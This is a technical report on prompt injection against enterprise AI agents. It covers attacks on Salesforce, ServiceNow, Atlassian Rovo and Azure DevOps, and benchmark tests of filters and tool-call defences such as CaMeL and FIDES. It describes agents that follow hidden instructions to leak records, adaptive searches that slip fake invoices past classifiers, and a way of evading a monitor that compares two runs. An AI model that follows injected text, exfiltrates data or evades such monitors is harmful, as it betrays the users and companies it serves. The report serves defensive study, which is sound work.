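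David C's rule of thumb is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If *R(x)* is the set of actions that party *x* may take, an ordinary system allows a call *c* if *c* is in *R(u)*, where *u* is the account the agent runs under. Under David C's rule, if the context window holds text by authors *a₁* to *aₙ*, the system would allow the call only if *c* is in *R(u)* ∩ *R(a₁)* ∩ … ∩ *R(aₙ)*, meaning that the account and every author may take that action.

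The rule would have stopped both attacks if it had been applied to Web-to-Lead. A stranger may only submit a lead, so the agent could not have queried the CRM after reading a stranger's lead. The rule would also have blocked much legitimate work. For example, a salesperson may want the agent to check whether a new lead is already a customer, which requires a query that strangers may not run. Each additional author can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so an assistant that has just read emails from forty companies could do almost nothing.

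The rule also depends on a reliable record of who wrote each passage, and copying text destroys that record. Måløy's altered financial report was an internal document by the time it spread the attack, but an outsider had written the harmful part.

### ServiceNow agents that recruit other agents

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents read and update those records. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the software-security company AppOmni, showed that limiting each agent to a few tools may not help if one agent can ask another for assistance.

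When a Now Assist agent cannot finish a task, a component called the Orchestrator searches the other agents on its team and picks the most suitable one. This requires that the underlying model supports the feature, the agents share a team, and each agent is "discoverable". All three conditions hold by default. Agents published to the same chat channel join the same team automatically, often without the customer noticing.

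For his test, Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that reads and summarises incident tickets and one that can read, create and update records. He then created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and had that user open a ticket. In its description, the user told any agent reading it to copy the text of a second, confidential ticket into this one, and said the agent could get help from other agents if it couldn't do this itself.

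The administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ordinary user's ticket. That agent could not update records, so the system brought in the agent that could. Both ran with the administrator's permissions, as Now Assist agents do by default, and the confidential text appeared in the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to a malicious user and, where the system could send email, to send records outside the company.

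In the ticket test, no data crossed the company's boundary. An allow list of web addresses has no address to check when an agent copies one record's contents into another, and to read the data the attacker only has to open a ticket they are entitled to see. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, describes an earlier case of the same kind at Atlassian, a maker of workplace software. An outsider files a support ticket, an employee's AI tool processes it with the employee's privileges, and the stolen data ends up in the outsider's ticket.

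ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello partly agrees, since he attributes the attack entirely to settings the customer can change. But ServiceNow chose the defaults, and an administrator who publishes two agents to the same channel has not obviously decided to let one instruct the other. Salesforce gave Capsule a similar answer, calling the data leak in PipeLeak "configuration-specific" because customers could have turned on human approval. Capsule replied that the defaults were insecure. The vendors have a point when a customer has loosened the settings, but Capsule's view seems better when the product shipped with insecure ones.

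Costello's article ends by recommending AppOmni's own monitoring product. His advice on configuration doesn't depend on it.

### Two ways into Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds a company's internal documents. Its assistant Rovo searches both and can also reach services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. In August 2026 two security companies published separate attacks on Rovo.

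PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which an employee finds a guide to organising a backlog of tasks, uploads it and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's web address and open the resulting link. Rovo does not ask for approval, and an employee who returns to the chat later sees only some sensible suggestions about tickets. PromptArmor adds that the injection could also arrive in a support ticket from a customer.

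Claude's web_fetch tool would not open an address that the model had composed itself, so Paul needed a maze of links to get round that rule. Rovo had no such rule, so the attacker got whole documents. An administrator could switch off web search for the whole organisation, but this did not disable the tool that opens pages, and the attack still worked.

Like SearchLeak, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) starts from a link. An address on Atlassian's own site could carry a prompt, and when a signed-in employee clicked the link, Rovo ran the prompt with that employee's permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* explains that Rovo's built-in research agent, which browses websites on its own, then sent the data out. Retrieval and theft happened in one run, which looked like ordinary research in the log. The researcher who filed the report,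 loacker, received a $6,000 reward (*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*). The demonstration took a private API key, which works like a password for software, from a Confluence page.

Atlassian fixed the link flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and the researcher confirmed the fix. PromptArmor reported the file attack on 23 May, received a case number, and wrote again in June and July. When it published on 5 August, it said that Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) found no change by 8 August and could not establish whether the July fix had affected the file attack. Neither disclosure reports a theft from a real organisation.

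PromptArmor calls its attack zero-click, but The Hacker News considers the term too strong because an employee must still give Rovo the file and ask for something. It is more useful to say only that no person approves the step in which the data leaves.

### Least privilege

The usual advice after such a disclosure is *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. It doesn't stop the model from following an injected instruction, but it limits what the instruction can achieve.

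How much it helps depends on how finely the company can divide the permissions. "May read leads" covers the whole database, and PipeLeak used all of that permission. If the software instead gave the agent only the lead an employee asked about, an injection in the form could steal only the record that contains it, which the attacker wrote. The agent could no longer check for duplicates or compare leads, but this may not matter if its job is to draft a polite first reply.

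Restricting email is harder for the same agent. Limiting it to addresses already in the CRM would not keep out an attacker, because a lead form normally asks for an email address and submitting the form would add the attacker's own address to the CRM. A sales agent has to write to strangers, and a company cannot use a list of approved recipients to identify the dishonest ones.

For ServiceNow, Costello recommends separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot reach one that rewrites them. An injection can still misuse any ability the team has. For Rovo, Varonis similarly recommends disconnecting unused services, keeping legal, HR, finance and security-incident material out of its reach, and switching off the browsing agents where teams do not rely on them.

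Least privilege is hardest to apply to assistants like Rovo and Copilot, because companies buy them for their broad access to company data. In both attacks, Rovo stayed within the employee's own permissions. If an employee can open ten thousand documents, the assistant can read all of them for every question, even though most are irrelevant. Atlassian also switches Rovo on by default for its paid plans. Administrators can block it for individual apps and, on the Enterprise plan, for groups of users. But on a site with several apps from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat stay available until an administrator blocks Rovo in all of them.

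### Human confirmation

The other common safeguard is to have a person approve an action before the software carries it out. ServiceNow calls this supervised mode, and Costello recommends it for every tool that can change records or send email. He says his attacks worked only where the tools ran unsupervised. Customers should also check a system setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does.

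Salesforce at first offered human approval as an option. After VentureBeat reported on PipeLeak, a spokesperson said that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now need human confirmation by default for actions involving email, according to Claw Times. This default probably protects against PipeLeak better than the trusted URL list could, because it stops the email however the injection is worded.

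Capsule objects that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. If a sales team's agent writes 200 emails a day and a person needs 30 seconds to read each one properly, approval takes an hour and forty minutes a day. That may still be less time than writing the emails. If the agent starts by itself when a form arrives, as in ShareLeak, the company also has to appoint someone to approve its emails, and customers who write at night wait until morning.

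A person can also approve a request without reading it, and is more likely to when attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, the same team meets one about every ten weeks, after approving thousands of harmless messages in a row. The cases here don't show how often staff would catch it, but that probably depends a lot on how odd the request looks beside the task. An administrator who asked for a summary of one ticket has a fair chance of noticing a request to copy another ticket into it. A salesperson who sees one more email to one more lead is less likely to notice an attack, particularly if the screen shows the recipient and subject but not the text. Asking for approval rarely, and showing the full content each time, would help with both the workload and the inattention, but it requires deciding in advance which actions are harmless.

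Vendors have got that decision wrong. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its user without approval, which seems safe because the user would have been the one to approve the email. The emails could contain images from outside sites, so opening an email sent data to the attacker, including links that let anyone who had them download the user's files. Rovo likewise treated opening a web page as reading, although the page's address contained the tickets' contents, so opening it sent them out. In one of the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot (Infosecurity Magazine, *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026), Copilot only created a document, and Microsoft's background software then opened the addresses inside it.

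An approval rule for email would have covered the Copilot Cowork case only if it included mail to the user's own inbox. It would have missed the Rovo and ReLeak attacks, and ForcedLeak, where the agent only displayed an image. A company that wants to rely on confirmation has to list every action that can move data to someone else, including updates to a ticket that an outsider can read, and then either ask a person to approve each one or use ordinary code to allow or block it.

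## Testing injection filters against an adaptive attacker

An injection filter acts before an agent reads an injected instruction, while least privilege and human confirmation take effect afterward. A company can put a filter in front of any model without changing the model or its tools. Many filters get near-perfect scores in their developers' own tests, but those tests mostly use known attacks.

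### Deleting, rewriting and marking outside text

Meta's PromptGuard, the academic PIGuard and ProtectAI's detector are *classifiers*, small language models trained on ordinary text and known injections. A classifier only outputs a score for how likely a passage is to be an injection, so an attacker can't make it send an email but can look for wording that gets a low score. In the tests below, software split each tool result into sentences, scored each one with the classifier and deleted those that were flagged.

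DataFilter is a *sanitiser*, a language model that rewrites text instead of scoring it. It takes the user's request and the tool result as input and returns the result without any injected instructions. Having the request lets it, in principle, distinguish instructions that belong to the task from those that don't.

Prompt-level defences don't delete any text. *Spotlighting* wraps outside text in delimiters, and the developer's instructions tell the model never to obey anything between them. A *reminder* is a sentence before each tool result that tells the agent not to follow any instructions in it. Both rely on the model to follow these labels, but Ye and colleagues found that models often infer who is speaking from the style of the text instead.

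### A fixed attack in a simulated bank

AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment, gives an agent working tools in simulated settings such as a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. The environment plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read, runs the agent, and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

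The usual attack is a fixed, hand-written template that is written to look like an important message from the user and asks the AI assistant to do something else first. Because the template never changes, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising its wording, even if it cannot detect the same request in other words.

### An attacker who can count successes

*AutoDojo*, which researchers at three US universities first posted in June 2026, uses AgentDojo's simulated banking, Slack and travel settings but replaces its attack template with a search for injection text that works. The three settings have 57 user tasks and 21 attacker goals, which combine into 389 cases.

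The attacker can insert text in one or more places that the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, but can't change anything else. The attacker knows from public research what kinds of defence exist, but not which one the target uses or what the user will ask. The only feedback is a count of successes. For example, an attacker who diverts payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive, but can't see failed attempts.

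If *C* is the set of user requests that lead the agent to read the same document, the score of an injected text *x* is

S(*x*) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case *c*, given *x*], summed over every *c* in *C*.

The bracket equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a text that works for many different requests ranks above one that worked once by luck.

The search begins with known attacks and their scores. In each round, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) receives the five best attempts so far, explains why they worked or failed, and writes one new text. The benchmark tests that text on the defended agent and adds its score to the list. If one approach stops improving, the model has to switch to another. After six rounds, the best new text becomes the attack. Against PIGuard, the attack success rate was 26.0% with two rounds, 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve.

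### Results on GPT-4o-mini

The researchers tested ten defences on five models. Six act on the text the agent reads, and the other four restrict its tool calls. The table gives the results for the six that act on text, tested on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Defence | Attack success, fixed template | Attack success, after search | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
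| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |

The search sometimes did worse than the template because *AutoDojo* requires the final text to differ from every attack it started with. A real attacker could keep the template where it works better, so the higher of the two figures is the more realistic estimate.

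PIGuard stopped every template attack on all five models, but after the search, more than a quarter of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, and more than half did in the banking setting. In one banking case, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file that the attacker partly controls. The template addresses the AI assistant and asks for a transfer, so PIGuard deletes nearly all of it and the agent makes no payment. The version found by the search looks like an ordinary bill, with a small fee, the attacker's account as the payee and a notice that the payment details have changed. Human accounts departments fall for the same kind of false invoice. PIGuard passes the text on unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker and tells the user that the bill is paid.

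PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the agent's clean utility by between a quarter and a half on every model, because they delete ordinary sentences that the agent needs. This can happen even with a fairly accurate classifier. Suppose it wrongly flags one ordinary sentence in 100, independently each time. A 30-sentence email then loses at least one sentence about 26% of the time, and a task involving five such emails loses at least one about 78% of the time. Many of these deletions do no harm, but a missing date or amount can ruin the task.

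Filtering reduced task completion even more on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and daily life. GPT-4o-mini completed one of the 60 ordinary tasks with ProtectAI in place, compared with 28 without a filter.

### When the model deserves the credit

Newer models mostly resisted the template without any defence. It succeeded in 6.9% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% (one case in 389) on Claude Haiku 4.5. A filter developer who tested only on Haiku could report almost no successful attacks even if the filter did nothing. A fair test has to report results both with and without the filter.

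The search raised the undefended rates only slightly, to 8.7% on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Haiku. PIGuard lowered Haiku's rate from 1.8% to 0.8% (seven cases to three), but clean utility fell from 70.2% to 47.4%, a loss few companies would accept for that gain.

The one-sentence reminder worked better on the newer models, which seem to follow such a warning more reliably than GPT-4o-mini does. It cut attack success after the search from 8.7% to 2.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 16.5% to 5.9% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, without lowering clean utility on either. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, PIGuard cut the rate only to 10.5% and halved clean utility. The researchers ran each combination once, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the reminder's effect on DeepSeek-v4-Flash was a drop from 64 successful attacks to 23.

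The new wording still worked against some capable models. With no defence, DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted the template more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard lowered the template's success rate to zero. The search then got 8.2% of attacks past PIGuard, a higher success rate than the template had against the undefended model.

### Tasks that leave the action to a document

Attack success also depended on how much the user had specified. *AutoDojo* sorts the user tasks into three types:

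- **Fully specified:** the request names the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to one given in the request.
- **Parameters left open:** the request names the action, but the agent has to look up some details, such as the payee and amount when it pays the bill in a certain file.
- **Action left open:** the request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

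On GPT-4o-mini, the searched attacks succeeded in 46% to 54% of the cases that left the action open, with PIGuard, ProtectAI or DataFilter as the filter. On fully specified tasks, they succeeded 17.3% of the time with PIGuard, 3.9% with ProtectAI and 20.5% with DataFilter.

The 46% to 54% range comes from only four user tasks and 24 cases, so it represents 11 to 13 successes, but other results point the same way. Without any defence, the template also did best on tasks that left the action open, at 87.5%, compared with 43.3% on fully specified ones. AgentDyn has 12 tasks that leave the action open. The same order appeared in its software and shopping settings but not in its daily-life setting, where the agent made similar tool calls whatever the user had asked, and so read similar amounts of injected text.

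A filter that looks for instruction-like text is designed for data that shouldn't contain instructions, but a to-do list consists of them. If a colleague wrote one line and an attacker wrote the next, both may be requests to send a file to someone, and the wording may not show which is genuine. Deleting both lines makes the task impossible, and keeping both lets the attack through. DataFilter compares the text with the user's request, but that doesn't help here because the user has asked the agent to carry out the tasks on the list.

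As with the EchoLeak email, more training data would probably not be enough. The researchers considered training a detector on the texts their search produced, but noted that an attacker could then rerun the search against the improved detector.

Many office tasks don't specify what action to take. In Costello's test of ServiceNow, an administrator asked an agent to deal with a ticket, so the agent relied on the ticket's text to determine what to do. Asking for a summary and a suggested category would have given the attacker less influence over the agent's actions. Developers can write such narrow requests into an agent that runs automatically, but they can't make every employee phrase requests carefully.

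### Restricting tool calls instead

The other four defences let the agent read everything but restrict what it does next. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. Ordinary code enforces the list, and the model can update it as the work proceeds. In DRIFT, a model plans the sequence of calls in advance and checks each new step against the plan. ROPE records the source of each sensitive value, such as the account number in a payment, and blocks the call if the value came from outside text. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before any outside text arrives.

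| Defence | Attack success, fixed template | Attack success, after search | Clean utility | Clean utility on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | Not tested |

These results are also for GPT-4o-mini. All four defences held up much better than the filters after the search, because rewording an injection doesn't change which calls the software permits. DRIFT's attack success rate still more than doubled, probably because it also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and that model is effectively another filter.

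Progent, DRIFT and ROPE also kept attack success at or below 11% on each type of task on GPT-4o-mini. Their worst result on any other model was Progent's on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where attacks succeeded in five of the 24 cases that left the action open. On many of these tasks, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, which blocked injected payments and presumably also genuine payments on the user's list.

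The defenses vary greatly in how much they reduce the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks. CaMeL allowed no attacks but completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks, and AgentDyn excluded it because it needs extensive security policies written for each setting. Progent reduced usefulness only a little in AgentDojo but left the agent nearly useless in AgentDyn. ROPE kept most of the agent's usefulness in both. However, four of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing. A strict version of ROPE's rule would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill whose account number appears only on the bill.

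### An attacker with 800 tries

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave the attacker many more tries and much more information. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations had found attack success close to zero for most of these defences, but the team raised it above 90% for most of them.

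For filters, they used an automated search like the one in *AutoDojo*, but it could try up to 800 texts per scenario and received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, attack success rose from 0% with the template to 71% with the search against PIGuard, from 15% to 90% against ProtectAI, from 26% to 94% against PromptGuard and from 28% to 99% against spotlighting. Successful searches against PIGuard typically needed about 46 tries.

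The 71% for PIGuard is not directly comparable with the 28.0% from the six-round search. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any attempt worked, whereas the six-round search reused one text for many user requests. The two tests also used different models as agents.

The longer search still gives reason to doubt the low rates on newer models. The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in these tests, but the search broke 75% of the scenarios with no defence and 49% with PIGuard. Haiku's 1.8% may be low partly because its attacker could try so little.

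More information doesn't always help the attacker. When *AutoDojo* also gave its search PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search concentrated on getting past the filter and produced texts that the agent ignored. An injection has to get past the filter and also make the agent follow it, which is one reason a weak filter can still be useful.

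MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the same tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user, so MELON flags an injection. Without any information about MELON, the search reached a 76% attack success rate on one model by finding texts that happened to work only in the first run. When given the design, it produced injections that told the agent to behave differently when summarising, and the rate rose to 95%.

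Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an outsider writing to a company normally can't. But an attacker can practise without contacting the victim, because anyone can download Meta's and Protect AI's classifiers, and the assistant that the target company uses is often available to buy.

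Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because their attacks could not succeed in most of the chosen scenarios. In these two studies, the four defences that restrict tool calls were therefore tested only against the weaker, six-round attacker.

### What a cheap filter is good for

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are fairly easy to deploy and they stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Such attacks seem to be common, since most injections Google's analysts found on public web pages used no advanced technique. Against the fixed template on GPT-4o-mini, DataFilter cut attack success from 58.6% to 12.6% and reduced clean utility by less than two points, but it requires an extra model call for each tool result.

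A filter can also slow an attack down. If it stops 80% of otherwise successful attempts, someone who keeps sending random variations needs about five times as many attempts on average, which leaves more traces in the logs. An attacker who practises on another system avoids most of these extra attempts. Adding more filters doesn't solve the problem either, since Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters.

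Much of the loss in clean utility (task performance when there is no attack) comes from deleting whatever the filter flags. A company could instead keep the text and require a person to approve any email or database change for the rest of that session. A false alarm would then take an employee a few seconds to handle instead of ruining the task, so the company could use a more sensitive setting. It should still choose the agent's permissions as if there were no filter.

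### A path without a filter

A filter protects only the text that passes through it. *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, July 2026) describes an attack that the security company Manifold Security found against a Microsoft product that already used spotlighting. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Its MCP server (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools) lets an agent read and change projects with the permissions of the employee who runs it.

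The attack starts with a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews. The attacker puts instructions in the description as a hidden comment. Azure DevOps does not display the comment on its web page, so the reviewer sees an ordinary description, but the server passes the full text to the reviewer's agent. In Manifold's demonstration, the agent then started an automated job in another project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted its contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them.

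Microsoft had added spotlighting to the tools that return wiki pages and build logs. These tools call a shared function that marks the text as external, but the tool that returns pull requests did not call it. The wiki page in the demonstration came through a protected tool, but it contained the secret, not the instructions, and marking text as external does not keep it confidential.

Adding the missing call would probably have helped a little, depending on the model. Spotlighting lowered the template's success on GPT-4o-mini only from 58.6% to 51.7%, and Manifold's attack worked with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code. A more reliable design would mark every tool result in one place, such as a *gateway* (software that handles all calls to the model), so that developers could add a tool without having to remember the marking.

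The attack also required an attacker who could already write to one project, a reviewer with wider access, and an agent that ran tools without asking for approval. Microsoft noted the first requirement and advised customers to review proposed changes before giving them to an AI tool. However, a reviewer reading the web page can't see the hidden comment. Microsoft called the behaviour a known class of AI risk and did not say whether it would change the code. As of 21 July 2026, The Hacker News had found no fix, no CVE number and no reported use of the technique outside Manifold's tests.

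The Hacker News recommends limiting a code-review agent's access to the project under review and giving it no tools for running pipelines, reading wikis or posting comments. To find out whether someone has already used the attack, a company can search open pull requests for hidden comments and check the agent's records for activity in other projects during a review.

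## Checking tool calls with CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", let no attack through in *AutoDojo*'s tests but left most ordinary tasks unfinished. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the design in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume outside text will sometimes mislead a model, so CaMeL limits what a misled model can do.

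### Two models and an interpreter

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The *quarantined model* reads emails, files and web pages but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary, such as "summary 1", which it can use to tell the software to display the summary.

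Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this pattern, which Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return their own address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it has read no injected text.

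CaMeL therefore records where each value came from. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. Where a line needs information from outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns an answer in a set format.
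3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities". A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with a *policy* for that tool. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Tracking data this way is called *information-flow control*. Willison points out that it also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the user's request but none of the emails or files. The quarantined model has an easier job and can be smaller, so it could run on the user's own machine.

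### Paying the bill in a file

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay the bill in a certain file. The privileged model might write this program:

```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = ask_quarantined("Find the payee's account and the amount due", bill)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

An attacker who can edit the file adds a line telling the assistant to email the company's payment history to an outside address. The privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the file, and the program contains no step that sends email. The quarantined model reads the injected line and may try to follow it, but it can only return an account and an amount, so no wording of the line can add a step to the program.

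The attacker can still change the values. If the bill gives the attacker's account as the payee, the quarantined model will correctly report that account, and the third line will pay it. *SPA* (2026) points out that such an attack needs no malicious instruction, because the agent carries out exactly the steps the user wanted.

A policy on `send_money` can catch the false payee, for example by requiring the employee's confirmation unless the account appears in the employee's own request or in the company's list of approved suppliers. The tags show that `details.account` came from the file, and the account isn't on the list, so the interpreter stops and asks the employee. A policy that covers only the payee would still let the attacker raise the amount on a genuine supplier's bill, so the company also needs a rule for amounts, such as a limit per supplier.

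The same policy stops a genuine first bill from a new supplier, since that account also appears only on the bill. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case with no attack present. A user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it, following the instructions on the bill. The paper's system refused the payment, as it would have refused one to a false payee. The software could not tell the two apart, and a person would also have to check with the electricity company to be sure.

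### What CaMeL guarantees, and when

Even without policies, CaMeL guarantees what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls *control-flow integrity*. The agent can make only the tool calls in a plan fixed in advance from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data can affect which branch of the plan the agent takes, but can't add a branch. Policies also guarantee that no call runs with arguments they forbid.

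These guarantees rest on several assumptions, the first being that the request really comes from the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and side channels (indirect signs, such as timing, that reveal private data). SearchLeak and RovoBlast put the attacker's text into the user's request through a link. CaMeL would have trusted that text and written a program to carry it out, so only a policy could have stopped the theft. Tool descriptions must also be trustworthy, because the privileged model reads them.

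The interpreter must track sources correctly, but researchers have found errors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that CaMeL's normal mode lost the "untrusted" tag when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, and reported this to the developers as a bug. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL also retries a failed program outside the part of the software that checks policies. The new program starts with clean tags even though it depends on error messages from the failed one. CaMeL censors those messages to limit the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

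CaMeL controls tool calls but doesn't check whether text is true. A quarantined model summarising a poisoned report could halve every figure in it, as Copilot did in Måløy's demonstration, without breaking any of CaMeL's rules.

Finally, the guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, connected three CaMeL agents with no policies switched on. One agent had access to a database containing an injected instruction to email its data to an outside address. A user asked another agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. That agent got the records from the database agent and passed the summary to a messaging agent as part of a request. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its privileged model read the injected instruction and added an email to the program. The researchers fix this by making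 agents pass instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. ServiceNow's agents, which recruit each other by default, would need a similar rule.

### How much usefulness it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's tasks with teams of agents, again without policies, on five models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5. Using CaMeL in each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and separating instructions from data between agents cut it to zero. Most of the reduction came from two older models. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance.

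On a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered clean utility by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points on the two strongest models. Much of this loss comes from requiring the privileged model to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers therefore first had to add the exact format of every tool's results to that tool's description. Better models seem to write this code more successfully.

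CaMeL's policies further reduce the share of tasks it completes, and better models may not remove this loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning the policies on roughly halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed, to 37.5%. Many of those tasks need a value that appears only in an untrusted file, so no planner can complete them without using untrusted data.

### Why a to-do list defeats the plan

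CaMeL works less well when the employee asks the assistant to do everything on a list. The privileged model has to write the program before it has access to the list's contents, which may call for actions as different as making a payment and scheduling a meeting.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines this difference. A task is *data independent* if some sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the user's files and mail contain, so a planner could choose that sequence without reading them. Otherwise the task is *data dependent*. Paying a bill is data independent if the program can pass the account to the payment tool without the planner seeing it, but doing everything on a list is data dependent. The paper classifies about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data dependent, 16 of them in the bank and Slack settings.

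A planner could write a loop that asks the quarantined model to choose a tool and its arguments for each line of the list. That program would work, but it would carry out an attacker's line just as it would the employee's. Control-flow integrity would still hold, since every possible call was in the plan from the start, but it would not stop the attacker's calls.

Costa and colleagues offer a compromise in FIDES, a research system from Microsoft. If the task is to create a calendar entry when an email requests a meeting, the planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and receives only the answer. An attacker who controls the email can influence that step by only one bit. The planner could also provide a short menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. This works for an assistant with a few routine duties, but if the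 duties are open-ended, the menu must be as long as the list of tools.

Ma and colleagues tested a request of this kind, in which the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in John's email about a code repository. DRIFT, which plans the calls in advance, rejected the first step because it departed from the plan. ROPE completed the task because the user had named John and the email system had verified the sender. ROPE would presumably also trust an outsider's text that John had pasted into the email. Across the three AgentDyn settings, CaMeL completed no tasks on any of four models.

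### Four other ways to check a call

FIDES labels each piece of data with its trustworthiness and its permitted readers. If employees A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read text that combines them. One FIDES policy allows a consequential tool call only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents, which would have blocked the email in PipeLeak.

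David C's rule takes away most of an assistant's privileges as soon as it reads a stranger's email. FIDES avoids much of this loss by hiding untrusted text from the planner, so the planner's trust level stays high. In tests with GPT-4o and a fixed attack, no injection broke FIDES's policies. FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the ordinary tasks in each of AgentDojo's four settings, compared with 70% to 99% for a plain agent. Reading a file as instructions still lowered the planner's trust level, which blocked many banking tasks.

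Progent's list of permitted calls needs neither a second model nor tags, and it can limit the arguments of each call. For the bill, the list might allow one payment without restricting the payee, so a payment to the false payee would go through. Updating the list during a task helps when the task changes, but it exposes the model that writes the list to the attacker's text.

ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it matches text from a trusted source, which may be the user's request, a sender the user named and the platform verified, or the user's own records. Ma and colleagues prove that, under such a rule, a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches an argument, however the attacker words that text. The proof assumes that the platform's records of origin are accurate and that the list of dangerous arguments is complete.

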